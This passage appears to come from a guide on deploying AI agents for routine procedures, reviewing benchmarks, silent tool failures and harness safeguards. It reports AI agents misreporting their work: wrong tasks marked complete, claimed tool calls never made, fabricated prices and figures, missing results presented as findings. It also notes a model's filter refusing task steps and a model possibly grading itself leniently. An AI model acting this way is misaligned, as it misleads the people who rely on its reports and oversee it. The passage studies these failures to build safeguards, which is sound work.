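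The warehouse score applies only loosely to returns, because SOP-Bench tests package inspection. A return also involves a refund, an order to match and a customer who may have sent back a cheaper item. Agents might do better or worse on returns. But the inspection procedure has the shortest text of the 13 procedures and one of the lowest difficulty ratings, so a company shouldn't assume that a short, simple SOP is safe to give to an agent.

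### Jobs marked as finished but wrong

With the ReAct design, Claude 4 Opus marked all 200 package inspections as complete and got 65% right. Nothing indicated which 70 were wrong. With the function-calling design, the same model completed 88 incorrectly. It marked at least 99% of tasks as complete in every procedure in the benchmark with both designs, so nearly all of its failures were recorded as completed tasks.

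At this rate, a warehouse that inspects 1,000 packages a day would receive 350 wrong results mixed in with 650 correct ones, and staff would have to inspect all 1,000 again to find the wrong ones. An agent that completed the same 650 correctly and handed back the other 350 would have the same task success rate but would save staff about two-thirds of the work. For an organisation deciding what to automate, the share of jobs that an agent finishes wrongly is therefore more useful than the task success rate. That share is the completion rate minus the task success rate.

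The agents' design and the scoring may explain part of this. An unfinished task lowers the task success rate as much as a wrong answer does, so guessing may improve an agent's score, while admitting doubt can't. Nandi and colleagues describe both agents as baselines, not as the best designs available. An agent that could hand back doubtful cases might have done so for some of the 70, but we can't tell from these results how many.

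### Why one model can score 45% or 97%

Claude 4 Opus scored 45% on aircraft inspection in the function-calling design and 97% in the ReAct design, with the same procedure and tools. Function calling did better at detecting falsified web traffic, scoring 79% against 60% for ReAct. Across all 13 sets of tasks, function calling averaged 68.2% and ReAct 72.4%, a much smaller gap than on either of those tasks. A score measures the model and its harness together, so a model's score in someone else's harness is weak evidence of how well a vendor's own product will perform.

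The number of tools an agent has also matters. Nandi and colleagues tested this on a video annotation procedure that needs six tools but comes with 20 others as distractions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 20.8% of tasks with all 26 tools and on 37% with only the six it needed. This was one model on one procedure, and 37% is still a poor result, but removing unnecessary tools takes little effort. A returns agent doesn't need the tool that changes supplier contracts, and removing it also prevents the agent from using it by mistake.

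Procedures with more branches were not clearly harder. The hard version of the referral procedure has 12 decision points and seven possible outcomes, while the easy version has three outcomes. Claude 4 Opus did about equally well on both, though it took 34% longer on the hard version in one design and 52% longer in the other. The video procedure has only two decision points but a much longer text, and agents did badly on it. Long instructions may be a bigger obstacle than complicated ones, but the two procedures also differ in subject and number of tools, so this comparison can't confirm it.

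A newer model can score lower than the one it replaces. In the ReAct design, Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 68.7% and its successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 63.3%. Claude 4 Opus averaged 72.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 68.3%. By a rough calculation, chance might produce a difference of two or three points with this many tasks, so both drops are probably real. In the function-calling design, the scores hardly changed between these versions. The researchers used the same harness for every model, and adjusting it for the newer ones might have restored the lost points. But a customer whose vendor replaces the model gets the new one with an unadjusted harness, and the product's interface would not show the difference.

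A model's overall ranking is a poor guide to how well it will do on any one procedure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average of the 11 models in the ReAct design, at 48.4%, but the highest score of all on video annotation. Llama 3.3 ranked seventh on average and first on customer service. Some of this may be luck, since the highest of 19 results is likely to have benefited from chance. A company that considered only the models with the highest averages would still have excluded both of these.

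### The same task, run several times

An agent can succeed on a task in one run and fail on it in the next. A success rate of 65% could mean that the agent always gets the same 65% of cases right, or that it gets each case right 65% of the time. The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate runs.

To estimate it, researchers run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

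pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, there are 70 ways to pick four runs and 15 ways to pick four successful ones, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15 ÷ 70, or about 21%. Raising six-eighths to the fourth power gives 32%, but that method overestimates on average. The benchmark's pass^k is the average over all its tasks.

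*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports this measure for three models on τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by another language model. Its retail tasks include cancelling orders, changing addresses, and returning or exchanging delivered goods. The agent has a written policy to follow, much like an SOP, and tools to look up and change orders. The researchers ran every task four times.

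OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of retail runs. Over four tries at each task, it succeeded every time on 58% of tasks (its pass^4 score), failed every time on 8%, and had mixed results on the other 34%. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have succeeded all four times on only about 39% of them (0.79 to the fourth power). The actual figure was higher because failures clustered on particular tasks.

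That clustering is useful, because an organisation can identify the kinds of case that always fail and leave them to staff. The 34% are more of a problem, because someone who tried each of them once would have seen many succeed and might have concluded that the agent could handle them. A warehouse processes each return only once, so the ordinary success rate is still the right way to predict how many of tomorrow's returns will go wrong. But similar returns arrive every day, and pass^k gives a better idea of whether a case that went well in testing will go well again.

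### Correct results reached by breaking the rules

SOP-Bench and τ-bench both judge an agent mainly by its results, but an agent can reach the correct result without following the procedure. Cao and colleagues call this corrupt success and describe four consistency checks on what an agent read, said and did. In each of the invented examples below, the drill ends up on the right shelf and the customer gets £80 back on their card.

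| Check | What it compares | How the return could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the rules | It restocks the drill without checking the recall list, and the drill happens not to be on it |
| Policy faithfulness | Its statements about the rules with the actual rules | It warns the customer about a fee for opened boxes that doesn't exist |
| Execution consistency | Its claims about its actions with its tool calls | It says it has emailed a receipt but never sent one |
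| Data faithfulness | The facts it gives with the results of its tool calls | It promises the customer £88 |

The failure in the first row is the most dangerous, and a test of end results is very unlikely to find it. In our earlier illustration, 50 of 10,000 returned items were recalled or hazardous. An agent that never checked for recalls or hazards would still put 99.5% of the items in the right place.

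Cao and colleagues then recalculated the success rates. They counted a run as a gated success only if the agent reached the correct result, passed all four checks, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. The retail results were as follows.

| Model | Success rate | Gated success rate | Share of successes that were corrupt | Pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
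| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |

Across the benchmark's two parts, retail and airline bookings, between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, and gated pass^4 ranged from 2% to 24%. The gate also changed the models' ranking. Mistral's model beat Kimi on plain retail success but fell behind it when success also required following the procedure.

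Customers might not have noticed much of this. All three models had perfect scores for polite tone, using the right account and protecting personal data. Mistral's model answered customers' questions in 98% of retail conversations but reported data faithfully in only 59%. In the airline part, it made up prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. A customer who gets a quick, courteous and complete answer has no reason to complain until the promised £88 turns out to be £80. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor substitute for comparing what the agent said with what its tools returned.

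The models also broke the rules in different ways. In the airline part, 78% of the violations in Kimi's corrupt successes involved misstating or breaking policy. GPT-5 repeatedly agreed to do something, got the customer's confirmation and then never made the tool call. An organisation that designs its safeguards around one model's failures would need to review those safeguards when it changes models.

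### How far to trust the figures on corrupt success

GPT-5 judged most of these conversations, including its own. The researchers checked a random sample of 150 of its reported errors by hand and agreed with 134 (89%). They also read all 131 airline cases it had called corrupt and confirmed between 94% and 95% for each model. Some of the false alarms were minor objections to wording, such as "forfeited" in place of "non-refundable".

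These checks show that most of the reported violations were real. They provide much less evidence about violations the judge missed, because nobody reports reading the runs it passed as clean. If GPT-5 judged its own conversations leniently, the violations it missed would be in those runs, and part of its lead over the other two models would come from that leniency. Missed violations could also mean that the true shares of corrupt success are higher than the published ones.

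The gate also counts every violation equally. An invented fee and an unauthorised refund each turn a success into a failure, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. Someone who tolerates a slightly wrong account of the refund policy will find the 24% too harsh. For patient intake, strictness seems about right to me, since a patient who hears that their insurance is valid may act on it.

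τ-bench has flaws of its own. Some of its tasks leave out legitimate ways to help the customer. In some cases one scoring rule accepts the alternative while another penalises the agent for changing the database at all. The simulated customer also sometimes confirms an action and ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never gets to carry the action out, and a run can succeed by accident. Some recorded failures are therefore unfair and some successes undeserved. Such problems aren't unusual. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, rated three as flawed and verified one. The other four had published too little information for a verdict.

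### What the tests leave out

In SOP-Bench, the dataset supplies the answer to every tool call. This makes the test repeatable, since two agents see the same data, but it also means the insurer's portal never times out, the recall list is never a week old, and a query about one patient never returns another's record. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalize an agent for accepting every tool result without question, a habit that could put the wrong insurance details on a patient's record in a clinic.

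Neither benchmark accounts for how serious each error is. The best setup in SOP-Bench was wrong 13% of the time on dangerous goods, but the score doesn't show whether it labelled harmless parcels as hazardous or passed damaged batteries as safe. A company would have to sort the errors into its own severity classes before using the score to make a decision.

The tests also involve no physical items, and the intake tasks involve no real patients. In SOP-Bench, an agent works from structured data that experts have already checked, whereas our warehouse agent depends on an employee's photographs and a hurried note about the battery. A real patient may misremember a drug's name, hand over an expired card or mention an allergy while talking about something else. τ-bench includes a conversation, but GPT-4.1 plays the customer in these experiments, and a language model following a script is probably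 easier to deal with than a person in a hurry.

### Newer models and real work

All of these results come from models released by the end of 2025, and newer models may well have improved at package inspection. The old percentages don't predict how a newer agent will score, but the differences between harnesses, the silent errors and the corrupt successes are reasons to test it for the same problems.

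More recent scores come from AutomationBench, a test by Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications. Its tasks span sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, and an agent has to get the right data into the right systems across several applications. According to the paper *AutomationBench*, the test includes decoy records and misleading inputs, and fixed code checks the final state of the data. Using code instead of a language model as judge avoids the problem of a model grading itself, but the check can't detect whether an agent broke a rule on the way to the right final state.

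According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of the tasks. eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench* relays a score of 41.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first above 40%, compared with 28.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't be compared with SOP-Bench's, because the tasks are different and apparently much harder for agents. They suggest that recent models still fail more than half of demanding office workflows, and that scores can rise quickly from one model to the next.

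Fable's 31.4% also needs a qualification because it is the combined score of two models. The safety filter on Fable 5.1 refused some steps, and Claude Opus 5 completed them before Fable finished the task. Opus 5 contributed to 260 of the 657 tasks, about 40%. A company that bought access to Fable without this fallback could expect a lower score. It would also have to decide what to do when the model refuses a step partway through registering a patient.

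In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks its own staff do. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round that gives an idea of what such failures look like. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee's work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. An intake agent would make a similar mistake if it took an insurer's error message as proof that a patient has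 no cover. The researchers stress that a score of 65% means a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back.

Epoch's tasks are research, writing and design, which are less like SOPs than any of the tasks in SOP-Bench. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better when the task was clearly defined, which suggests they would do better on routine procedures. The choice of tasks also makes the overall result look worse, because the researchers removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

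### Using a score to choose what to test

People who build benchmarks can fairly say that they never offered them as approval for use. Nandi and colleagues present SOP-Bench as a way to study agents without costly experiments in live operations, and they call for rigorous testing on realistic procedures before deployment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on three benchmarks of digital office work to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

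Benchmarks are clearly useful for screening products before longer trials. A warehouse with ten candidate products can't run a month-long trial of each. If one of them gets half of the package inspections wrong in the harness its vendor sells, the warehouse has a good reason to try the others first. A high score justifies only moving on to the next test, because it may come from tools that supply the answers or from an agent that skips checks that rarely matter.

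The score on the most similar procedure is a better filter than an overall average, as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama illustrate. A buyer should also ask the vendor which model version and harness produced the score, how many tools the agent had, and how many times each task was repeated. The most revealing figure may be the number of tasks the agent marked as complete but got wrong, which vendors seldom advertise. If the vendor can supply records of the benchmark runs, someone who knows the procedure can read 20 or 30 of the successful ones to see whether the agent checked the recall list.

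## Checking tool results and actions

An agent can check the recall list as instructed and still put a recalled drill back on sale, because a wrong "no match" from a week-old copy of the list looks the same as a correct one. Every tool call passes through the harness, which makes it a natural place to test replies and stop actions that shouldn't go ahead.

Some tool failures are obvious, such as when an insurer's portal times out, an order system refuses the agent's login, or a query returns an error message. In a silent tool failure, the response looks valid and carries no error message but is wrong for the request. Web systems usually send such a response with the status code 200, which means only that the server handled the request without reporting a problem.

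### Where silent failures come from

One common cause of wrong results is a filter that the other system ignores. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when the range was written with a comma, as the vendor expects. With a hyphen instead, it returned 160,884, the same number as for companies of every size. Writing "vice_president" where the vendor uses "vp" returned zero. None of the replies contained an error message. An intake agent could make the same mistake by sending a visit date in a format that the insurer's portal doesn't recognise.

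Lists can also arrive incomplete. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) describe a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as all of them. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific tools available through ToolUniverse, a platform that connects language models to research databases. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces (APIs) and 25 in the code that adapts those interfaces for agents, which suggests that a better model would prevent few of the failures. The researchers picked tools whose documentation suggested problems, so the total doesn't show how common such failures are.

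A result can also go wrong because something changed after the agent was built. A record that was correct last week may now be out of date, or a new software version may give a different answer to the same question. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example of the latter in *RITE*. A tool describes a viewer of local football videos as interested in "local sports", but after an update it returns "blockchain" because one of the videos mentioned digital fan tokens. Both labels are valid values, so no software reports an error.

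*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports at least one kind of silent failure in 11 of the 15 public research APIs it tested. Ten ignored a plausible but wrong filter name and returned the count for all records, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. When asked for too many results per page, six of the 14 APIs that could be tested for this returned fewer without an error. Insurers' portals and warehouse systems may behave better or worse than these research APIs, but a buyer can test them with the same kinds of bad request.

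Some of these failures are easy to prevent. Li and colleagues sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. When the machine-readable description of a tool restricted the permitted values, a forbidden value produced an explicit error in all 111 cases. When the restriction appeared only in a sentence meant for human readers, 44 of 61 cases failed silently. In a related test, 12 language models failed on all 88 attempts to use a vocabulary that the documentation showed only by example. After the researchers added the full list of values to the description, the failure did not occur in any of 89 attempts. The researchers work for Monid, whose platform carried the calls, so they have an interest in promoting good tool descriptions, but they published an identifier for every call so that others can look it up. A clinic could apply the same remedy by having its insurance tool accept dates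 in only one format and reject any other.

### What agents do with a wrong result

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks. In most trials, a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed field or returned a plausible wrong value. In the 1,694 analysable trials, agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time and a wrong value 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may not reflect detection of the wrong value. The wrong values rarely changed the final state of the systems, since agents mostly repeated them in their reports instead of acting on them. An intake agent, however, registers the patient when the insurance result is "valid", so it would act on a wrong value.

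Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases and made a tool fail in 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of these runs ended in what the researchers call a confident fabrication, a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent stated as fact. In one run, the agent received only half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent's arithmetic was correct, but the report would still mislead a manager.

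The type of failure mattered more than the model. Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. Denied permission led to fabrication in 15.3% of runs, and in 78.1% the agent admitted it had no answer. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not reduce it when data was partial, where an agent that doesn't know half the rows are missing has no reason to think the instruction applies.

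RITE measures how a wrong value affects the rest of a job. Zhang and colleagues built 167 matched cases from nine e-commerce workflows in use on an internal company platform. Each case has three versions, which differ only in whether one tool result is correct, plausible but wrong, or an explicit error. Ten models continued the job from that point.

| Tool result | Tasks completed, lowest to highest model |
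|---|---|
| Correct | 72% to 83% |
| Explicit error | 51% to 56% |
| Plausible but wrong | 28% to 40% |

The researchers say that silent errors roughly halve success. On average, success fell slightly further, to about 42% of its level with correct results. Models detected the wrong value in only 21% to 34% of cases. When they did, 39% of runs succeeded if the agent never called the source tool again and 66% if it did. In RITE, a repeated call could return the correct value, so recovery was always possible, but a week-old recall list would give the same wrong answer every time.

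A better prompt doesn't appear to solve this. Kraishan added a line asking two of the models to check each result, and detection didn't measurably change. Zhang and colleagues added a separate step in which the model considered whether to trust each result. Three models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but they completed only a few more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more. Newer models may do better, but an organisation has little reason to rely on a prompt alone.

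### How SilentGuard tests a result

Dip and colleagues moved the decision from the model to the harness. Their system, SilentGuard, uses invariant checks, which test whether a tool result satisfies a relation that must hold if the tool works correctly, so the harness can run them without having the right answer.

The main check is the count identity. Suppose an agent queries a system for the number of recalled power tools in the returns area (figures are illustrative). The correct answer is 4, but the system doesn't apply the recall condition and returns 60, the number of all power tools there.

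1. It asks for the number of power tools that are not under recall. A working system would reply 56, but this one ignores the condition again and replies 60.
2. It asks for the number of power tools, with no recall condition, and gets 60.
3. It adds the first two counts and compares the sum with the third. In a working system 4 + 56 = 60. Here 60 + 60 = 120, so at least one reply must be wrong.
4. It repeats the test for the other condition, using recalled items that are not power tools and then all recalled items.

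In symbols, N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A), where N(X) is the number of records that match X. The check takes two extra queries for each condition. It can raise a false alarm if the stock changes between queries or if some records have a blank recall status, since those belong to neither group.

In the value swap, a simpler check, the harness repeats a query with a different value for one filter. An identical result suggests that the system ignored the filter. In the tests of public APIs, the check caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names.

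After the checks, the harness follows a fixed rule. It releases a result that passes. If a result fails, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new result only if that passes. After a second failure, the response depends on how reliable the check is:

- If the check is exact, like the count identity, the harness withholds the value and tells the agent that it couldn't be verified. It also refuses a final answer that relies on an unverified count.
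- If the check is a pattern learned from past results, such as "power tools weigh less than 5 kg", the harness leaves the value visible and adds a warning, because the pattern itself may be wrong.

SilentGuard can withhold based on a learned pattern if it estimates the pattern's false-alarm rate at 1% or less. It calculates the estimate as 1 ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of correct results that fitted the pattern, so withholding requires at least 98 examples. No pattern in the experiments had more than 52, so the learned patterns only produced warnings.

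### Withholding compared with warning

The main test had 36 counting tasks, six types of silent fault and seven models with freely available weights. Without protection, the agents gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of runs with a fault. When the harness withheld values that failed a check, the rate fell to 1.7%. When the harness used the same check only to warn the agent, the rate was still 70.1%.

In a related test, a second model reviewed each result using the check's evidence. When it flagged a result as suspicious, the agents still reported the number 77.4% of the time, so they had not simply overlooked the problem. Telling agents that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer reduced wrong answers after a warning to 18.2% on average, though the rate ranged from zero for one model to 59% for another.

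A warning can be enough for some models. It cut the share of wrong answers given by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 89.4% to 11.3%, but two other versions, Terra and Luna, still answered wrongly 53.9% and 63.2% of the time with a warning. Withholding kept wrong answers to 1.4% or less for all three. A clinic that relied on warnings would therefore have to retest them whenever its vendor changed the model.

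SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. If a quarter of tasks involve a silent fault, it answers 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. An unprotected agent answers 90%, and 24.6% of those are wrong. Over 1,000 tasks, SilentGuard would give about 22 wrong answers instead of 221, and roughly 30 fewer right ones. The number of unanswered tasks, which a person has to handle, would rise from 100 to 330. Faults are probably less frequent in real systems, so fewer tasks would go unanswered. The checks also lengthened the average faulty run from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds.

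The 1.7% applies only to faults that the count identity can detect. Dip and colleagues later wrote six new types of fault and tested the harness without a language model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller improvement. They also had the harness repair failed counts by calculating them another way. On the new faults, 49 of the repaired counts were wrong but marked as verified, which is a strong reason not to repair patients' records automatically.

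The researchers also tested agents on nine real APIs, with documentation that gave one filter the wrong name. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a much simpler check. The harness compares each request with the vendor's published list of parameters and rejects unknown names. Used alone, this check left 21.0% of answers wrong. It is probably the first check to install, since it needs no extra queries and the agent can correct its request straight away.

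### A second model as reviewer

Software companies also offer language models as reviewers. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes free IBM software that includes two such checks. The first examines a tool call before it runs. Fixed rules find missing fields and wrong data types, and a language model judges whether the agent picked the right tool and whether its values came from the conversation. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, this check raised GPT-4o's success rate from 47.0% to 48.5% and its pass^4 from 26% to 30%.

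In the second check, a model reads the tool's reply and judges whether it accomplished the request. This check is meant to catch replies that have a success code but whose text reports a problem, such as "Service under maintenance". According to Wright and colleagues, it nearly doubled one measure of success on a set of database queries. But when an insurer wrongly replies "valid", the reply contains nothing suspicious for a reviewer to notice. When Dip and colleagues let the harness block whatever a reviewing model flagged, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. When the same reviewer was given the results of the extra queries, only 6.1% were wrong.

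Kaynar and colleagues got a similar result with a monitor that combines code and a stronger language model. The code checks, among other things, whether the numbers in the agent's answer appear in the tool results. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% on partial data. Comparing the answer with the tool results can miss a total calculated from half the rows, because that total is consistent with the rows the agent received.

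### Applying the checks to insurance, stock and recalls

Most calls in patient intake and returns look up a single record, and exact checks are harder to find for these lookups. Dip and colleagues reviewed 84 documented operations in public APIs. All 43 searches and lists allowed an exact check, but only 5 of the 16 lookups by identifier did. An organisation therefore has to work out relations that suit its own tools.

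For insurance, the value to swap can be the date. Suppose the 28-year-old's cover began on 1 March 2026 and her visit is on 7 December. The portal returns "valid" for the visit, and the harness queries it again for 1 February, before the cover began. If the reply is "not covered", the date made a difference. If it is still "valid", the portal may have ignored the date, or she may have had an earlier policy with the same insurer. Using a date before her birth would rule out an earlier policy. Some portals will reject a date that old, but an error about the date at least shows that the portal read it.

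The closest published test used iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings that silently ignores dates in the wrong format. When the documentation gave the wrong format, unprotected agents answered incorrectly in 97.1% of runs. With SilentGuard's value swap, 20.0% of runs produced a wrong answer, 77.1% produced no answer and only 2.9% produced a correct one. In a clinic, the same fault would send most patients to the desk, which would be a nuisance, but staff would soon report it and someone could correct the date format.

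For stock, the harness can read the record back after the agent changes it. If returning the drill raises the open-box count from 6 to 7, the next reading should be 7. But another employee may have sold or added a drill in the meantime, so looking for a stock movement with this return's number is safer than comparing totals. Some systems also take a minute or two to show a change. Dip and colleagues include this check in their list but did not test it.

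Other checks take only a few lines of code. The check that compares membership numbers with the insurer's reply can also compare dates of birth. The recall list should have today's date, and the number of records received should equal the total the system reports.

All of these checks can pass when a record is consistent but false. If the patient's employer cancelled her cover on Monday and the insurer hasn't recorded it, the portal will still return "valid" for today and "not covered" for February, as a working portal should. Dip and colleagues built an API that gave false counts and matching answers to the checking queries. Their full count check caught 2.8% of its false answers. The harness can't find such an error by sending more queries to the same system.

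### Comparing records with the patient and the parcel

Checking against a source outside the system can catch some of these errors. For example, two patients at the intake desk may share a name and even a date of birth. Another identifier, such as an address or phone number, helps tell them apart, as long as it comes from the patient and not from the record being checked. Asking "What is your date of birth?" is better than asking "Were you born on 4 May?", because a patient who is distracted or hard of hearing may simply say yes to the second question.

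At the returns bench, a scale can check the parcel against the product's known weight. If the drill, battery and case together weigh 2.4 kg (an illustrative figure), an empty box will fail. A cheaper drill that weighs 2.3 kg may pass, but a photograph of its serial plate will not match the order. The two checks work well together because each can catch returns that the other misses. Neither can detect damage inside the battery, so a person still examines it.

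To set the permitted difference in weight, the warehouse can weigh a few dozen genuine returns and see how much they vary. A tolerance of 50 g might delay a refund because the customer kept the manual, while a tolerance of 500 g might let through a return with a missing battery.

### Preconditions on actions

The harness can withhold a wrong result after a tool returns it, but checks on actions have to run before the tool call, because the harness can't stop a payment that has already gone out. These checks are needed because many tools accept any correctly formatted request, even one that the organisation's policy forbids.

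Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such checks on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the bookings in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The researchers then wrote four rules in code that checked each booking change against the current records before it was made, and either allowed it or blocked it and gave the agent a reason. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same when they repeated the test with three times as many runs. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs (pass^5) rose from 8% to 26%. The more capable GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. Some of the gain may come from the reasons given for blocked changes, which tell the agent what to fix.

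Nearly all the correct blocks came from one rule, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its blocks were correct. But code applies a rule the same way every time, even when the rule is wrong. A rule about baggage blocked 42 changes, 40 of which the agent should have made.

The cancellation rule also protected the airline in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the rule handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without it in at most one of 16. The rule was applied to the booking data rather than to what the customer said. Similarly, a returns rule should use the purchase date from the order, whatever the customer writes on the form.

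Even a very simple precondition can help. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), the harness refused every change to a record until the agent had logged a successful verification. None of 467 changes went ahead without one, compared with 4.3% for an agent without the rule, and task success did not fall. The rule confirms only that a verification is on file, so a change still goes ahead if the verification tool failed silently.

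For our two procedures, the preconditions might be as follows.

| Action | The harness allows it only if |
|---|---|
| Refund the drill | The order contains this serial number, nobody has refunded it before, the return is within 30 days, and the amount is no more than the price paid |
| Restock the drill | Today's recall list has no match for the serial number, and a named employee has passed the battery |
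| Register the patient | Both insurance results are "valid" for this patient, the pharmacy result is "yes", the risk levels are within the clinic's limits, and no possible duplicate record is waiting for review |

The recall check applies to restocking, not the refund, because a customer who returns a recalled drill should still get their money back.

Someone also has to decide whether an action goes ahead when the rule checking it crashes. In the airline experiment, the harness let the action go ahead, which avoids needless blocks in a study. A warehouse should instead block restocking when a rule crashes, because a drill that waits an hour does far less harm than a recalled one that reaches a customer.

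### Limits and permissions

Preconditions check one case at a time, so they can miss a fault that affects every case slightly. Limits on amounts reduce the damage from such a fault. Our warehouse might allow the agent to refund up to £100 per item and £15,000 per day (illustrative figures). If a normal day's refunds come to £12,000, the daily limit will seldom stop a legitimate refund. If a fault made the agent pay every customer twice, the limit would stop it at £15,000 instead of letting the day's total reach £24,000. A limit per customer is also useful, because someone who can't claim £400 at once may send in five claims of £80.

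Least privilege means that the agent's account has only the permissions its job requires. The returns agent needs to read orders and the recall list, write a grade and request a refund. It should not be able to edit the recall list, raise its own limits or change the card that receives the refund. The intake agent may propose merging two patient records, but only a staff account should be able to merge them. The order system and the health-record system should enforce these restrictions as well as the harness, so that they still hold if the harness has a bug.

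An agent also should not have tools it doesn't need, for the reasons given with the video annotation test. It must treat text from customers, labels and documents as data, not instructions. Narrow permissions limit the harm if it fails to do so.

### Paying a refund only once

Suppose the agent sends the £80 refund and the payment system times out. The request may have been lost, it may still be waiting in a queue, or the payment may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. The agent sees the same timeout in each case. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing.

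The obvious precaution is to check whether an action has already taken effect before repeating the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a software layer that does this and reports that it made agents more reliable. With a payment, for example, the check works if the payment has either gone through or been lost, but it can fail if the payment is still in the queue.

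Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often actions were duplicated in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. The leading models, which were told to act exactly once, repeated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the confirmation was lost, and in 56% when the request was still on its way. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs.

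Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in the queue. If a request is lost, the agent must eventually send it again to finish the job. A slow request that is still in the queue at that point looks the same as a lost one, so the agent will resend it too, and the customer will be paid twice.

The solution is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with the request. The service carries out a request with a given label at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. If both attempts carry the label "return 20417, drill, refund", the customer gets £80 once, whichever arrives first. When every service in Li's test accepted keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In the runs that still had duplicates, the agent had left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. The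 harness can prevent this by building the key itself from the return number, the item and the action. When code attached a key to every request, 99% of runs completed the task without a duplicate.

Each refund's key should identify the individual item. If two drills in one parcel both need refunds and share a key, the payment company would discard the second refund as a repeat. Before relying on keys, the warehouse should send the same refund twice in the company's test system and confirm that only one payment appears. If the company doesn't support keys, the harness should pass any timed-out refund to someone who can ask the company what happened, instead of sending it again.

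The agent's own report is no safeguard against duplicates, because the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the runs that had one.

### What rules in code cannot decide

"Within 30 days" is exact enough for code to check, but "light scratches" and "reasonable wear" are not. At intake, code can detect that a patient reports a penicillin allergy missing from her record, but it can't determine whether the patient or the record is right. It can block the next step until a named clinician enters a decision, but it can't measure how carefully the clinician thought about it.

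Correctly blocking an action can still leave the task unfinished. In one airline task, the agent repeatedly ran into the same rule and failed all five runs because it never found a permitted alternative. A harness should allow two or three attempts and then hand the case over.

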